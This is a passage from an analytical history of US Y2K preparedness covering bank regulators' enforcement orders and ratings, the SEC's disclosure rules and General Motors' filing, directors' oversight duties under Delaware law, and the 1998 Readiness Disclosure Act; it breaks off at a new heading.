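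The FDIC's *Order to Cease and Desist* (1997) against Farmers and Merchants Bank, one of the three, listed sixteen unsafe practices or violations, starting with the board's failure to supervise the bank. Y2K was another, and most of the others were ordinary weaknesses in running computers, such as too few trained staff and no proper disaster plan. The order therefore addressed a badly run computer department as much as the date fault. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the charges.

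The bank had 60 days to list all its hardware, software, data files and connections with suppliers and customers, 120 days to assess its business borrowers, and 270 days to finish repairs. The regulator also set 31 December 1998 as the deadline for completing tests and the trigger date for replacement plans. If the bank could not prove by then that a system was ready, it had fifteen days to adopt a plan for replacing it by July 1999.

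Directors had to review almost every document the order required and record the review in their minutes. An outside consultant, acceptable to the regulators, had to report to them at least monthly. The bank also had to describe the order to its shareholders. Joe Hudson, an executive vice president at the bank, told American Banker that regulators wanted "to send a message to the other bankers" and that the bank had already replaced a system it knew to be outdated. He may well have been right about the message, since a month later the FFIEC told every board in the country to expect quarterly reports.

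### Binding guidelines and the Zia order

Until the autumn of 1998, the FFIEC's papers were guidance that examiners checked banks against. In October the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS, all the member agencies except the NCUA, turned the main points into formal standards, the *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Year 2000 Standards for Safety and Soundness*. They put these into force immediately, without first asking for comments, because time was short.

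The standards required banks to complete most tests of their own critical systems by 31 December 1998, most tests of suppliers' systems by 31 March 1999, and everything by 30 June. The quarterly report to the board now had to be in writing and include customer risk. Directors also had to consider Y2K before a merger or a large new computer project, since either could take programmers away from the repairs.

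If a bank fell short of the standards, its regulator could demand a plan for correcting the fault, normally within 30 days. A bank that failed to produce an acceptable plan, or did not carry it out, would receive an order that a federal court could enforce without a prior hearing before the agency. Breaking the order could lead to fines. The standards were binding, but the agencies issued them as guidelines so that they could choose when to act. A regulation would have obliged them to demand a plan from every bank that missed a standard.

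Regulators had mostly used milder measures so far. American Banker's *OCC, FDIC Move Against Banks Said to Be Lagging* reported that autumn that the OCC had taken formal action against six banks and a service provider, and the FDIC against seven banks. The FDIC had also used 163 board resolutions, in which directors commit their bank to corrections, and 70 memoranda of understanding. The OCC had taken several hundred informal actions that it did not make public.

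The strictest rules for a board came in the Federal Reserve's *In the Matter of Zia New Mexico Bank* (December 1998). The directors of Zia, a two-branch bank in Tucumcari, had to meet at least every two weeks to review the Y2K work and send full minutes to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas within five days of each meeting. Monthly progress reports were also due. Within ten days, the bank had to appoint a senior manager for Y2K who was acceptable to the Reserve Bank and answerable to the board. It had 30 days to submit plans for repairs and tests, and 45 days to assess its important customers and submit a contingency plan. It could not change an approved plan without permission.

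The Financial Services Regulatory Report, a law firm's newsletter, noted similar demands on a bank in Adairsville, Georgia, the same month, and advised other banks to expect more.

New Mexico closed Zia in 1999, before the rollover, when the bank had assets of $16.8 million. According to American Banker's *Capital Briefs*, the state's regulator blamed inadequate capital and bad loans, not Y2K. The Federal Reserve had addressed the capital problem too, ordering the bank in January to raise more. The board therefore had to meet every two weeks about computers while trying to save a failing bank.

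### From 1,046 poorly rated institutions to five

Examiners rated each institution's Y2K work as satisfactory, needs improvement or unsatisfactory. The table covers banks and thrifts, which numbered about 10,300 in 1999. It combines figures from American Banker, including those in *Only Five Banks Left in Federal Regulators' Year-2000 Doghouse*.

| Date | Needs improvement | Unsatisfactory | Total below satisfactory |
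|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 1998 | not given | not given | 1,046 |
| 31 March 1999 | 313 | 24 | 337 |
| 30 June 1999 | 78 | 11 | 89 |
| Late 1999 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In an April 1999 letter to chief executives, *Year 2000 Readiness Assessments*, the FDIC warned that a poor rating could lead it to refuse a bank's applications, fine it, mark down its management and raise its deposit insurance premium. According to American Banker's *Testing Lag Causes Slight Drop In Year-2000 Readiness Grades*, the FDIC's chairman, Donna Tanoue, told Congress that month that every bank the agency supervised with a rating below satisfactory would receive a formal order. By midyear, all 89 institutions still rated below satisfactory were under enforcement actions. Tanoue credited the improvement in ratings to close supervision and the banks' own efforts.

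She was probably right about supervision, though the fall in numbers does not prove it. Federal agencies also caught up over the same period, even though no regulator could give them orders. Everyone was working faster as the date approached. The better evidence is that regulators identified banks that were behind, told their directors exactly what to do and by what date, and checked whether they had done it. They lifted the order on Putnam-Greene soon after midyear 1999.

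The regulators started late. GAO testified in March 1998 that they were behind the schedule it recommended and late in issuing key guidance, although they had already identified several hundred institutions at high risk of missing the deadline. They issued their testing guidance in April 1998, eight months before banks were due to have tested most of their own critical systems.

### Boardrooms without a regulator

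In February 1999, fourteen months after bank directors received their instructions, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained that boardrooms saw Y2K as merely technical. Its summary gave no figures for this, so it is hard to know how many boards it meant. The committee found the heavily regulated industries of insurance, investment services and banking furthest ahead, and 95 per cent of banks, thrifts and credit unions had satisfactory ratings. Health care, oil, education, farming, food processing and construction lagged. Gartner had found that 64 per cent of hospitals had no plans to test their repairs.

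Banks had advantages besides regulation. A bank calculates interest by date on every account, so its managers could see the danger more easily than a builder's could. Large banks also had more money and programmers than a rural hospital. But these advantages do not explain why small banks did so well. The committee reported that more than 40 per cent of small businesses planned to do nothing about Y2K. Unlike most other small businesses, small banks had examiners who visited them and asked to see the board's papers.

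The committee also complained that most industries reported on their own readiness, which it compared to students grading their own tests. Bank ratings were better because outside examiners assigned them.

### Did the ratings reward paperwork?

Some of the regulators' critics thought a satisfactory rating proved only that a bank had its paperwork in order. James Leach, who chaired the House banking committee, raised this doubt at an April 1999 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services' *Finalizing Bank Preparedness for the Year 2000* (1999), when he spoke of "the elusive definition of satisfactory itself". He noted that private firms that assessed banks were less confident than the regulators, and that inspectors general at several agencies had questioned how thorough or accurate the examinations were. John LaFalce, the committee's senior Democrat, added that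 terms such as "substantially in compliance" meant different things at different agencies, and even within one agency.

The FDIC's criteria from that month partly support the critics. To earn a satisfactory rating, a bank had to be on course to finish testing its critical systems by 30 June. The other four conditions covered its assessment of customers, its strategy for informing the public, its contingency plan and its method for checking that plan. A bank could therefore lose its satisfactory rating because of a document even if its computers worked. This seems to have happened to most of the last five. None was still using untested computers, and American Banker reported that most were on the list for failures such as poor documentation, which one official called "not a big deal".

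Banks had to test their systems, and no other paperwork could replace testing. The FDIC told Congress that examiners also considered a bank's resources and the competence of its managers. The FFIEC wanted banks to keep enough documentation for a reasonably knowledgeable outsider to understand which tests they had run, on what, and with what results. Without those files, an examiner would have had to repeat the tests or take the manager's word. Such files could also reveal inadequate testing, as they did when GAO read the FAA's test files and discovered that the agency had not properly tested its radar system.

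This paperwork probably took most banks little time, but nobody measured it well. The four agencies that issued the October 1998 standards estimated the extra record-keeping at between 20 hours a year per bank (the Federal Reserve) and 68 (the FDIC). The standards were identical, so the difference suggests guesswork. None of these figures includes the testing itself. Any fixed burden also weighs more on a small bank, and at midyear 1999 the institutions rated unsatisfactory had average assets of $47 million, against $630 million for those rated satisfactory. Small banks may have done less of the work, or they may have been worse at documenting it.

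Secrecy made the ratings harder to judge. Horn had published every agency's grade, but bank regulators refused to name poorly rated banks because they feared depositors would rush to withdraw their money. As a result, neither customers nor outside experts could compare a rating with what they knew of the bank. The regulators were also reporting to Congress on a programme they were responsible for, and a falling number of bad ratings made them look good. By the end of 1999, too few banks had poor ratings to test whether the ratings predicted failures.

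The ratings were good evidence that a bank had listed its systems, tested the critical ones and told its directors, but weaker evidence that the systems would work, especially where the bank had relied on tests run by others. Regulators shared this doubt, so they required contingency plans even from banks that had passed every test.

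## How the SEC made companies disclose their readiness

Bank regulators could decide what directors read because they supervised the banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, had no such power over a carmaker or a supermarket chain, but it could decide what publicly traded companies had to cover in their regular reports to it. In 1997 and 1998 it required thousands of companies to describe their Y2K work in these reports. Anyone could read them, unlike bank ratings, which stayed secret.

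### From a staff bulletin to a formal release

Company reports already included a section called Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), where managers explain the company's finances and must discuss known uncertainties that are likely to have a material effect. A fact is material if it is important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. On 8 October 1997 the SEC's staff issued a bulletin reminding companies that these rules applied to Y2K.

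The SEC did not want a special rule for Y2K. Two weeks after the bulletin, Brian Lane, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, explained why to a Senate subcommittee in *The Disclosure Obligations of Public Companies Presented by the Year 2000* (Lane, 1997). He said investors were best served by having all the material information about a company and did not need statements that some issue was not a problem. Many companies could therefore legitimately leave Y2K out of their filings.

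In November 1997 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the subcommittee, introduced a bill that would have made every public company disclose five kinds of information about Y2K, whether or not it was material. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which he later chaired, credited the bill with making the SEC redouble its efforts. The SEC's staff revised the bulletin on 12 January 1998. The new version of *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 5* (1998) told companies to ignore their repair programmes when judging whether Y2K was material, and to avoid stock wording that would fit any company. But the bulletin gave only the staff's opinion, and the Commission had neither approved nor disapproved it.

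On 29 July 1998 the commissioners replaced it with their own guidance, the SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998), which took effect on 4 August. The SEC could base enforcement actions on it. Chairman Arthur Levitt wrote to executives at more than 9,000 companies, telling them to consult the guidance for their next quarterly report. His letter is reproduced in the SEC's *Chairman Levitt Sends Letter to Public Companies re Year 2000 Disclosure* (1998). In November the agency answered the most common questions companies still had in the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure* (1998).

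### What 1,023 companies had told investors

The commissioners acted because the staff bulletins had led more companies to mention Y2K but not to say much about it. Commissioner Laura Unger presented the figures to Bennett's subcommittee in June, in *Disclosure of Year 2000 Readiness* (Unger, 1998). The phrase "Year 2000" appeared in only 10 per cent of the annual reports filed in the first four months of 1997, in 25 per cent of quarterly reports after the first bulletin, and in 70 per cent of annual reports after the revised one.

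Counting a phrase is easy. The staff then read what 1,023 companies in a range of industries had written, and found this:

| Subject | Companies disclosing something | Companies disclosing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in assessing the problem | 92% (27% had finished) | 8% |
| Plan for repairs | 57% (9% in detail) | 43% |
| Timetable | 36% | 64% |
| Checks on suppliers and other partners | 49% | 51% |
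| Money spent so far | 8% | 92% |
| Estimated cost | 22% | 78% |
| Whether Y2K was material | 81% (67% thought it was not) | 19% |

The staff had picked only companies that mentioned Y2K at all, so these figures flatter American companies as a whole.

The first and last rows are hard to reconcile. Sixty-five per cent of the companies had not finished their assessments (9 per cent had not begun), yet 67 per cent had told investors that Y2K would not be material to their repair costs or operations. These figures add up to 132 per cent, so at least 32 per cent of the companies must have told investors this before finishing their assessments.

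Some critics read the figures too harshly. *Countdown to Year 2000*, in the trade magazine ESJ, concluded that 73 per cent of the companies had not begun to repair any code. But that total includes the 8 per cent that had disclosed nothing about their assessments, and companies often repaired some systems while still assessing others.

Unger offered two explanations for the thin disclosure. Many companies seemed to believe that Y2K was material only if the repairs were expensive, and overlooked what would happen if the repairs failed. Companies may also have feared that any forecast would lead to lawsuits, since several class actions over Y2K were already under way. The Senate committee reported that many corporations had indicated to its staff, off the record, that they would rather pay an SEC fine than see their share price fall. Nobody can check these remarks, but the preference would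 have been rational for a company that was badly behind.

### The gross test

The July release dealt with the first of Unger's explanations directly. Under the SEC's existing rules, managers who knew of an uncertainty first asked whether it was reasonably likely to come about. If they could not rule it out, they had to assume that it would, and to disclose it unless a material effect was not reasonably likely. For Y2K, the SEC reduced this to two conditions. A company had to make a disclosure if either of these was true:

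- it had not finished assessing its Y2K issues;
- the consequences of those issues would be material "without taking into account the company's efforts to avoid those consequences".

The second condition is the gross test. The company judges its risk as if its repairs would not work.

A hypothetical garden-tool maker earns $40 million a year, and its managers regard anything above $2 million as material. It is spending $1.2 million on repairs. If its order system failed in January 2000, it would lose $9 million of profit, and if its only motor supplier stopped delivering, it would lose another $3 million. The managers think each failure will have a 5 per cent chance of happening once the repairs are finished.

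| | Net basis | Gross basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of repairs | $1.2 million | not the measure |
| Order system fails | 5% × $9 million = $0.45 million | $9 million |
| Motor supplier fails | 5% × $3 million = $0.15 million | $3 million |
| Total | $1.8 million | $12 million |
| Material (above $2 million)? | No | Yes |
| Result | The company may stay silent | The company must disclose |

On a net basis, the company avoids disclosure because of the 5 per cent estimate, which is the managers' own opinion of work they have not finished. Investors cannot check it. If the true chance were 10 per cent, the net total would be $2.4 million and the company would have to disclose even on that basis. The gross test does not depend on the managers' confidence. The SEC compared it with the accounting treatment of pollution, where a company had to show its liability separately from any money it hoped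 to recover, unless the recovery was probable.

The managers could drop the $3 million from the total if the motor supplier sent a written assurance that it expected to be ready, though the remaining $9 million would still be material. They could also subtract a payout from an insurance policy written specifically for Y2K if the cover was broad enough. Once the company had substantially completed its testing and its checks on suppliers, it no longer had to assume failure and might not need to disclose anything, though the SEC still encouraged it to report its status.

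The condition about unfinished assessments applied to a different group of companies. An assessment was not complete until the company had taken reasonable steps to verify that every important supplier and customer would be ready. Companies usually did this by sending questionnaires. A company that had repaired all its own systems but had heard nothing from its main supplier could not claim to have finished its assessment.

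Hardly any company could avoid both conditions, and the SEC expected the vast majority to disclose. In October 1997 Lane had defended the right of many companies to say nothing. Nine months later, the agency had come close to what Bennett's bill would have required by reinterpreting a rule it already had. But because both the tool maker in the example and a company in real trouble had to write a Y2K paragraph, investors could tell them apart only by reading what the paragraphs said.

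### The four subjects

The SEC wanted each company's Y2K disclosure to cover its readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans, with figures where practicable. Companies were to update the disclosure in almost every quarterly and annual report.

The SEC suggested that a company describe its readiness much as it would to its board of directors. Such a description is usually in plain English and answers questions such as "will we be ready?" and "how far along are we?" This was practical advice, since a company that had briefed its directors properly had already done most of the drafting. But directors hear the answer in private and can ask follow-up questions. Managers writing for investors know that competitors and shareholders' lawyers will also read what they write, so the public version was likely to be vaguer.

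The description had to cover embedded systems, which few companies had mentioned, as well as ordinary computers. It also had to give the work's current phase and a timetable for the rest, and the SEC pointed companies to the five phases in GAO's guide. The SEC was particularly worried about testing, and asked companies to consider reporting what percentage of their systems they had tested and how.

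Companies had to disclose material Y2K costs, both those already incurred and those still to come. A new system normally counted as a Y2K cost if the company had replaced the old one early because of Y2K, but not if it would have bought the new one at that time anyway. In its November answers, the SEC gave the example of a semiconductor manufacturer that hired consultants and bought software but never tracked its own staff's hours. The company should disclose what it spent on consultants and software and admit that it had no figure for staff time. Accounting rules made the timing awkward for managers, because they had to charge the cost of modifying software against profit as they spent the money and could not set money aside in advance.

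For risks, the company had to describe its "most reasonably likely worst case" scenario. When companies asked what this meant, the SEC explained that they should describe what would happen if their systems failed and they had to fall back on their contingency plans. A company did not have to describe a collapse of the electricity grid unless it learned that a material disruption was reasonably likely. But if its sole supplier of a component refused to say whether the parts would work, and the company therefore could not tell whether its own products would, it had to tell investors that it did not know.

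Finally, companies had to disclose their contingency plans, such as stockpiling raw materials or preparing to change suppliers. In 1998 many had no plan, and they had to disclose that, along with whether and when they intended to write one.

A company that covered all four might still have to disclose more. The SEC's examples included a company whose Y2K manager had left and banks under supervisory orders, and it cited the orders against the three Georgia banks. It also noted that one company's disclosure could require others to make their own. If a big telephone company warned of an interruption, its customers might have to warn their own investors.

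### Protection for forecasts

Most of this information was about the future, and companies feared that shareholders would sue them if it turned out wrong. In private lawsuits in federal court, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave them some protection, known as a safe harbour, for forward-looking statements such as projections and plans. The company had to attach meaningful warnings about what might cause a different result, and it lost the protection if it knew the statement was false.

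In much of the July release, the SEC sorted Y2K statements into those the Act's safe harbour covered and those it did not. The safe harbour covered forecasts, such as the date by which a company expected to finish testing, but not statements of fact, such as whether it had made an inventory, had a contingency plan or had reached a particular phase. Estimates of future costs were also covered, unless the company put them in its financial statements. If a company reasonably relied on its suppliers' assurances when predicting its own readiness, the safe harbour covered those assurances too, as assumptions behind the forecast.

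The SEC encouraged companies to make forecasts but left them open to liability if they misreported what they had already done. This was sensible because managers know whether testing has started but can only predict whether it will finish on time.

Companies had not used the safe harbour well. In the staff's survey, 59 per cent had included safe-harbour language that neither mentioned Y2K nor appeared near the Y2K disclosure, and only 7 per cent had placed a specific warning beside that disclosure. The Act did not accept boilerplate warnings, so much of this language may not have protected them in court. The safe harbour also gave no protection against the SEC, and at the time of the release it did not apply in state courts.

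### What General Motors disclosed

General Motors' *Form 8-K* (1999), filed in April, is an example of a serious attempt at disclosure. It contains a revised version of the company's 1998 MD&A, which General Motors had to restate because it was separating from its parts maker, Delphi. The Y2K part covers all four subjects in about two pages.

GM had found roughly 7,600 business information systems and 1.7 million other items, such as personal computers, network equipment and the chips in factory machines and lifts. It considered about a quarter of the business systems critical. GM told investors that it had substantially completed the inventory, assessment and repair phases of its seven-phase Y2K program, with a small number of systems left for 1999. It had also reviewed the electronics in its cars and trucks from roughly the last 15 years and found no Y2K faults.

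GM did not tell investors how many critical systems it had tested or how many remained. It said it was removing "unimportant" systems from its inventory and would not repair them, but it did not say how many. Reclassifying systems had improved federal agencies' percentages in 1998, and outsiders could see this because the agencies published their totals. Readers of GM's filing could not tell how much of "substantially complete" came from repairs.

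GM's account of its suppliers was franker. About 100,000 sites around the world supplied the company. A trade association had sent questionnaires to about half of them, and about half of those had replied, so after more than two years of work GM had written answers from roughly a quarter of the sites. It had also made more than 2,400 visits to suppliers it considered critical, and it was offering workshops and consultants to the weaker ones. GM believed that a substantial majority of its suppliers were making acceptable progress, but it did not disclose how many critical suppliers were at high risk, the figure that would have mattered most to an investor.

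GM estimated the total cost of its Y2K programme at $710 million to $780 million. This included $450 million to $520 million of its own spending and about $335 million of work by Electronic Data Systems (EDS), a computer services company that GM had owned until 1996. These two parts add up to $75 million more than the total, probably because GM counted one payment in both. It would owe EDS exactly $75 million in early 2000 if the systems EDS had repaired caused no significant disruption. About $445 million, or around 60 per cent of the total, had been spent by the end of 1998. GM separately listed $30 million of other projects that it had brought forward because of Y2K.

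GM did not expect its Y2K spending to be material. It had expensed $145 million in 1998, when it earned $3.0 billion from continuing operations. If repair costs had been the only measure, as in the misunderstanding Unger had described, GM could have argued for disclosing nothing.

The weakest part of GM's disclosure was its worst-case scenario. GM expected "some localized disruptions" affecting particular processes, plants or suppliers for a short time, and gave no figure for them. A few pages earlier, the same document described the effects of strikes at two component plants in Flint, Michigan, which lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 1998, cut production by 371,000 vehicles and cost GM $1.5 billion after tax. A computer failure at a parts factory would probably not have stopped it for seven weeks, but GM could have used the strikes to tell investors what each week without a critical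 part might cost.

Contingency plans were still general. GM said it might consider emergency teams, stockpiles and alternative sources of parts, and expected to put specific plans in place from the middle of 1999. The SEC allowed this, requiring companies without a finished plan only to say so and give a timetable. The fictional small bank in the previous section told its directors more about its deposit system than GM told the public about any one of its systems.

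### Did investors use the disclosures?

Companies wrote more about Y2K after the July release. In its third report to Congress on Y2K, the SEC (1999) described a December 1998 survey in which disclosure had improved significantly in every industry the staff reviewed, although the staff still had some concerns about its quality. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that far more companies had addressed Y2K in their filings for the third quarter of 1998, but that many had revealed little of significance. Researchers who examined large companies in three industries found that all of them mentioned Y2K but only slightly more than half estimated its cost. That share was still well above the 22 per cent in the SEC staff's survey of companies of all sizes.

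Few investors seem to have asked for more. In August 1999 IR Impact, a magazine for investor-relations staff, interviewed companies for its article *Countdown continues*. The manager in charge of Y2K at the British insurer Royal Sun Alliance said enquiries were a steady trickle and, if anything, slowing, and Cisco's head of investor relations also reported low interest. Some professionals did pay attention, such as Michael Mayo, who followed bank shares at Credit Suisse First Boston and had cut his earnings estimates for four banks in May, partly because of Y2K. He told the magazine that disclosure was only one of his inputs, that most of it was "fairly boilerplate", and that an analyst's job was to go beyond it.

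Economists later looked for an effect on share prices, usually with event studies, which measure whether a share moves differently from the market on the day of an announcement. The event study *Y2K* (2008) found that bank shares did not rise when banks announced that they had solved the problem. It found some evidence that investors worried about banks in difficulty, though the sample of such banks limits that result. Another event study, covering a wider range of companies, found no significant movement overall. Shares rose by 0.76 per cent on average when a company announced that it had won Y2K work, and fell by 0.36 per cent when one announced that it was ready. Among companies that declared themselves ready, the shares of those that had spent more did better. The study took this as a sign that investors could tell which companies had a serious problem.

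These results don't show whether investors read the disclosures. If investors already expected a bank to finish its repairs, as they reasonably might when examiners were visiting, the news that it had done so would not move its share price. The studies also measured reactions to announcements, whereas the SEC's rules worked mainly through paragraphs inside long quarterly reports. Investors received those paragraphs along with the company's profits, so it would be hard to isolate their effect on the share price.

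The cost figures, at least, were of some use to researchers, though that was not the SEC's main purpose. *Y2K spending by entrepreneurial firms* found systematic patterns in what companies spent, which random or invented figures would not have produced, and inferred that accounting disclosures of computer spending were informative. Anderson, Banker and Ravindran, in *Value implications of investments in information technology*, called the countdown a uniquely visible case of computer spending by US companies. They argued that companies that renewed their systems for Y2K may have put themselves in a better position for electronic business.

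The disclosures may have mattered most inside the companies. The Senate committee called them a blunt tool for raising awareness and planning in industries that its members could not otherwise reach. Under the SEC's rules, managers who had not finished their assessment or written a contingency plan had to admit it in a public document. Some presumably did the work to avoid the admission. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and it would be hard to isolate from the other influences on companies in 1998 and 1999.

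### Boilerplate and the missing model

Companies most often asked the SEC what a good disclosure looked like, but it declined to give them an example. It feared that everyone would copy a model, and it thought that companies and industries differed too much for one example to suit them all. Lane had made the same argument to Congress in 1997, quoting the agency's 1989 view that a flexible approach "elicits more meaningful disclosure" and that specific requirements could encourage boilerplate. The SEC did say that it might publish several contrasting samples after seeing the filings for the third quarter of 1998.

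The SEC's fear that a model disclosure would lead to boilerplate was reasonable, but companies wrote boilerplate without one. A law firm's advice to its clients, republished as FindLaw's *Year 2000 Law Bulletin*, may explain why. It told companies to watch the filings of others in a similar position to learn the "state of the art". Lawyers who follow that advice will write similar paragraphs even without an SEC example. The SEC refused to supply one, so the companies' own lawyers set the standard, and their main concern was avoiding lawsuits.

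By contrast, the SEC required the firms it regulated directly, such as stockbrokers and investment advisers, to file separate reports on the same four subjects of readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans. In July 1999 the SEC (1999) announced that investors could search more than 27,000 of these reports on its website. Brokers had to answer a set question about their progress on mission-critical systems, so the SEC could add up the answers. In August 1998 a third of the brokers were no more than half finished. The following spring, among the large firms whose reports the staff had analysed first, 56 per cent had finished and none was below half. The SEC had no comparable figures for public companies, because they had not all answered the same question.

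With a standard form, companies would have defined "mission-critical" in their own ways, as the federal agencies did, and could have improved their percentages by reclassifying systems. Still, the SEC could have let companies choose their own wording and required a few figures: critical systems found and tested, critical suppliers that had given no assurance, and money spent against the total expected. Investors would probably have wanted these figures, since many managers would have been uncomfortable publishing them. The July release recommended a chart, partly so that investors could compare companies, but made it optional.

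Confident general statements could hide unfinished work. Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank in New York, told IR Impact about a poll of some 900 computer professionals, most of them at large companies. They were very confident of their own progress, yet a third were still waiting for a supplier to deliver a mission-critical program. Sheila Green of the consulting firm Cutter Consortium pointed out that companies in bad shape, which had the most to reveal, had the least reason to do so, and she thought the lack of pressure from regulators made this worse.

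That pressure was weak for most companies. The SEC had previously acted over poor MD&A disclosure, including in cases against Bank of Boston and America West Airlines in the 1990s, and Lane had reminded Congress of them. In April 1999 it wrote to the finance chiefs of companies whose Y2K disclosure it thought could be better. But by August, IR Impact reported, the SEC had fined and censured securities firms over Y2K but not public companies. A law that Congress had just passed to limit Y2K lawsuits seemed likely to reduce the pressure further. The pressure on British companies was even weaker. Guidance from the country's accounting standards body did not specify where in a company's reports the disclosure belonged, and an official of the panel that reviewed company accounts said this made it hard to know who was responsible for enforcement.

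Two weeks before the rollover, Levitt was still promising to consider enforcement. In a letter of 17 December 1999, which the congressman John Dingell released through House Commerce Committee Democrats' *Dingell Releases Final SEC Y2K Response* (1999), the SEC confirmed that it would consider fines, cease-and-desist orders or injunctions against companies that had failed in their Y2K disclosure duties. Companies that reported by the calendar year had already filed their last quarterly report of 1999 in mid-November, and their next regular report would come out after the rollover had shown whether their computers worked.

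## Directors' duties, lawsuits and the liability laws

The SEC threatened fines over poor disclosure, but directors had more reason to fear private lawsuits. If a company's computers failed, customers could sue it for goods that never arrived. Shareholders could then sue the directors personally for the money the company had lost. In *Year 2000 Diligence From The Corner Office* (1998), the law firm Hancock Rothert & Bunshoft warned directors to expect such suits after any significant Y2K loss. By mid-May 1998 it knew of six Y2K lawsuits, five of them class actions, in which a few claimants sue on behalf of a large group.

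### What Delaware law asked of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what directors owe their shareholders. Lawyers advising boards on Y2K relied on Chancellor William Allen's 1996 Delaware opinion, *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*.

Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients whose treatment the government funded. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud, and its fines and settlements came to about $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf to recover the money. The two sides agreed to settle, and Allen had to estimate how strong the shareholders' case was to decide whether the settlement was fair.

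Allen began with losses that follow from a board's decision, where the business judgment rule protects directors. If they made the decision in good faith and by a rational process, they are not liable for it, even if a judge considers it "stupid" or "egregious". He reasoned that judges and juries are badly placed to second-guess business decisions, and that shareholders who want better judgement can elect other directors.

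A board can cause a loss by never considering a subject. In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoing. Chancellor William Allen read that ruling narrowly in the 1996 Caremark case. Directors may assume that employees are honest, but their duty of oversight requires them to try in good faith to make sure that a reporting system exists and gives them timely, accurate information about the company's business and its compliance with the law. How detailed the system should be is a business judgement.

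Directors breach the duty only through a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. Allen admitted that this test was hard for shareholders to meet, but he thought it still benefited them because a stricter one would discourage able people from joining boards. He called the claims against Caremark's directors "extremely weak." The company had internal and external auditors, a written guide to contracts with doctors, and a telephone line for reporting illegal conduct, and its lawyers had advised that the contracts were legal. Allen approved a settlement whose main result was a new compliance committee.

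Allen was approving a settlement without a contested trial, and Delaware's Supreme Court did not adopt his reasoning until 2006, so directors preparing for Y2K were relying on one respected judge's view of the law. His liability test also dealt with directors who ignored violations of the law, whereas a company with a date fault had usually not broken any law.

### A board that funds part of the repair

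In *Y2K Remediation*, the lawyer Robert Crotty described a board that had done everything right but was told that the repairs would not be complete. Even finding out how much work remained would be enormously expensive. Crotty advised the company to decide what it would leave unrepaired and to write down why. He thought this record might matter more than the record of repairs, since a repaired system would probably cause no trouble.

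Crotty used embedded chips as an example. Some experts believed that 5 to 20 per cent of them would mishandle dates and that 2 per cent of those, or one to four of every thousand chips, would fail completely. The other faulty chips would keep working but might produce wrong data. Crotty thought that if finding every faulty chip would endanger the company, the board could decline to pay for the search, provided it had first done the analysis and made a good-faith effort.

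Suppose a food wholesaler's managers tell the board in June 1998 that repairing everything will cost $5 million. The board spends $3 million on ordering and payroll. It does not repair the warehouse refrigeration controls, because engineers expect few faults and staff can check temperatures by hand. In January 2000 the controls in one warehouse fail overnight and $4 million of stock spoils. Shareholders sue the directors, pointing out that the remaining repairs would have cost only $2 million.

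They would almost certainly lose, because the board weighed the cost against the risk, had a fallback, and recorded this in its minutes. The comparison between $4 million and $2 million, which nobody could have made in 1998, is irrelevant under the business judgment rule.

Now suppose the board approved $3 million because that sum was in the budget, and never asked what it left out. As Crotty noted, the rule protects only judgements that somebody has made, and this board made none about refrigeration. The shareholders would still have to show a sustained failure of oversight, which would be very hard if the board had received Y2K reports every quarter, even poor ones.

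Directors faced the greatest legal risk if they read in 1999 that the controls had failed their tests and did nothing. Shareholders could then argue that the directors knew of the danger and ignored it, which looks much more like bad faith than a budgeting mistake does.

None of this protected the company itself. Customers could sue it for breach of contract, and people made ill by spoiled food could sue it for negligence. Directors had further protection because Delaware allows a company's charter to free them from paying damages for mere carelessness, as Caremark's did. The legal danger to a director who took Y2K seriously was therefore small, probably much smaller than the warnings of 1998 suggested.

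The warnings probably still did some good. Hancock Rothert & Bunshoft told directors that ordinary reporting would often miss Y2K risks, because they were spread throughout the company and needed specialist knowledge. It advised many companies to set up a separate reporting system. Bank directors already had one, because regulators required quarterly reports.

### Protecting what companies said

Fear of lawsuits also made companies reluctant to tell each other what they knew. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem had been told since its first hearing that companies were holding back information that would help others with their repairs, in case it proved inaccurate. A valve maker might receive hundreds of questionnaires asking whether its valves were ready. If it said yes and was wrong, customers could use the answer against it in court, so it was safer to answer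 vaguely or not at all.

Congress responded with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), which Clinton signed on 19 October. It protected companies in several ways:

- **Honest mistakes.** A person suing over a false Y2K statement had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than usual in civil cases, that the statement was material. The claimant also had to prove that whoever made it knew it was false, meant to deceive, or was reckless about its accuracy.
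- **Labelled disclosures.** If a company put a statement in writing and marked it as a "year 2000 readiness disclosure", opponents generally could not use it in court to prove that its contents were true.
- **Passing information on.** A trade association could repeat a manufacturer's statement without liability if it made clear that it had not checked it, unless it knew the statement was false or meant to mislead.
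- **Cooperation.** Competitors could work together on Y2K repairs until July 2001 without breaking antitrust law, provided that they did not fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts.

The Act did not stop regulators from enforcing their own disclosure rules. It did not protect companies against securities claims over their SEC filings, so a company that failed the gross test could not use it to excuse a misleading report to investors. It did not cover advertisements to consumers or change directors' duties to shareholders. As Clinton (1998) pointed out in *Statement on Signing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, the Act also did not limit liability for the failures themselves. If the valve maker honestly but wrongly called its valves ready, a customer could not win damages over the letter but could still sue over the valves.

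The Act made it less risky for a company to answer a questionnaire, but also gave it less reason to answer carefully. Customers still had to test, as bank regulators had already concluded when they stopped accepting suppliers' certificates. There is little sign that the Act led to a surge of answers, since many of General Motors' suppliers had still not answered their questionnaires six months later.

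### The Y2K Act

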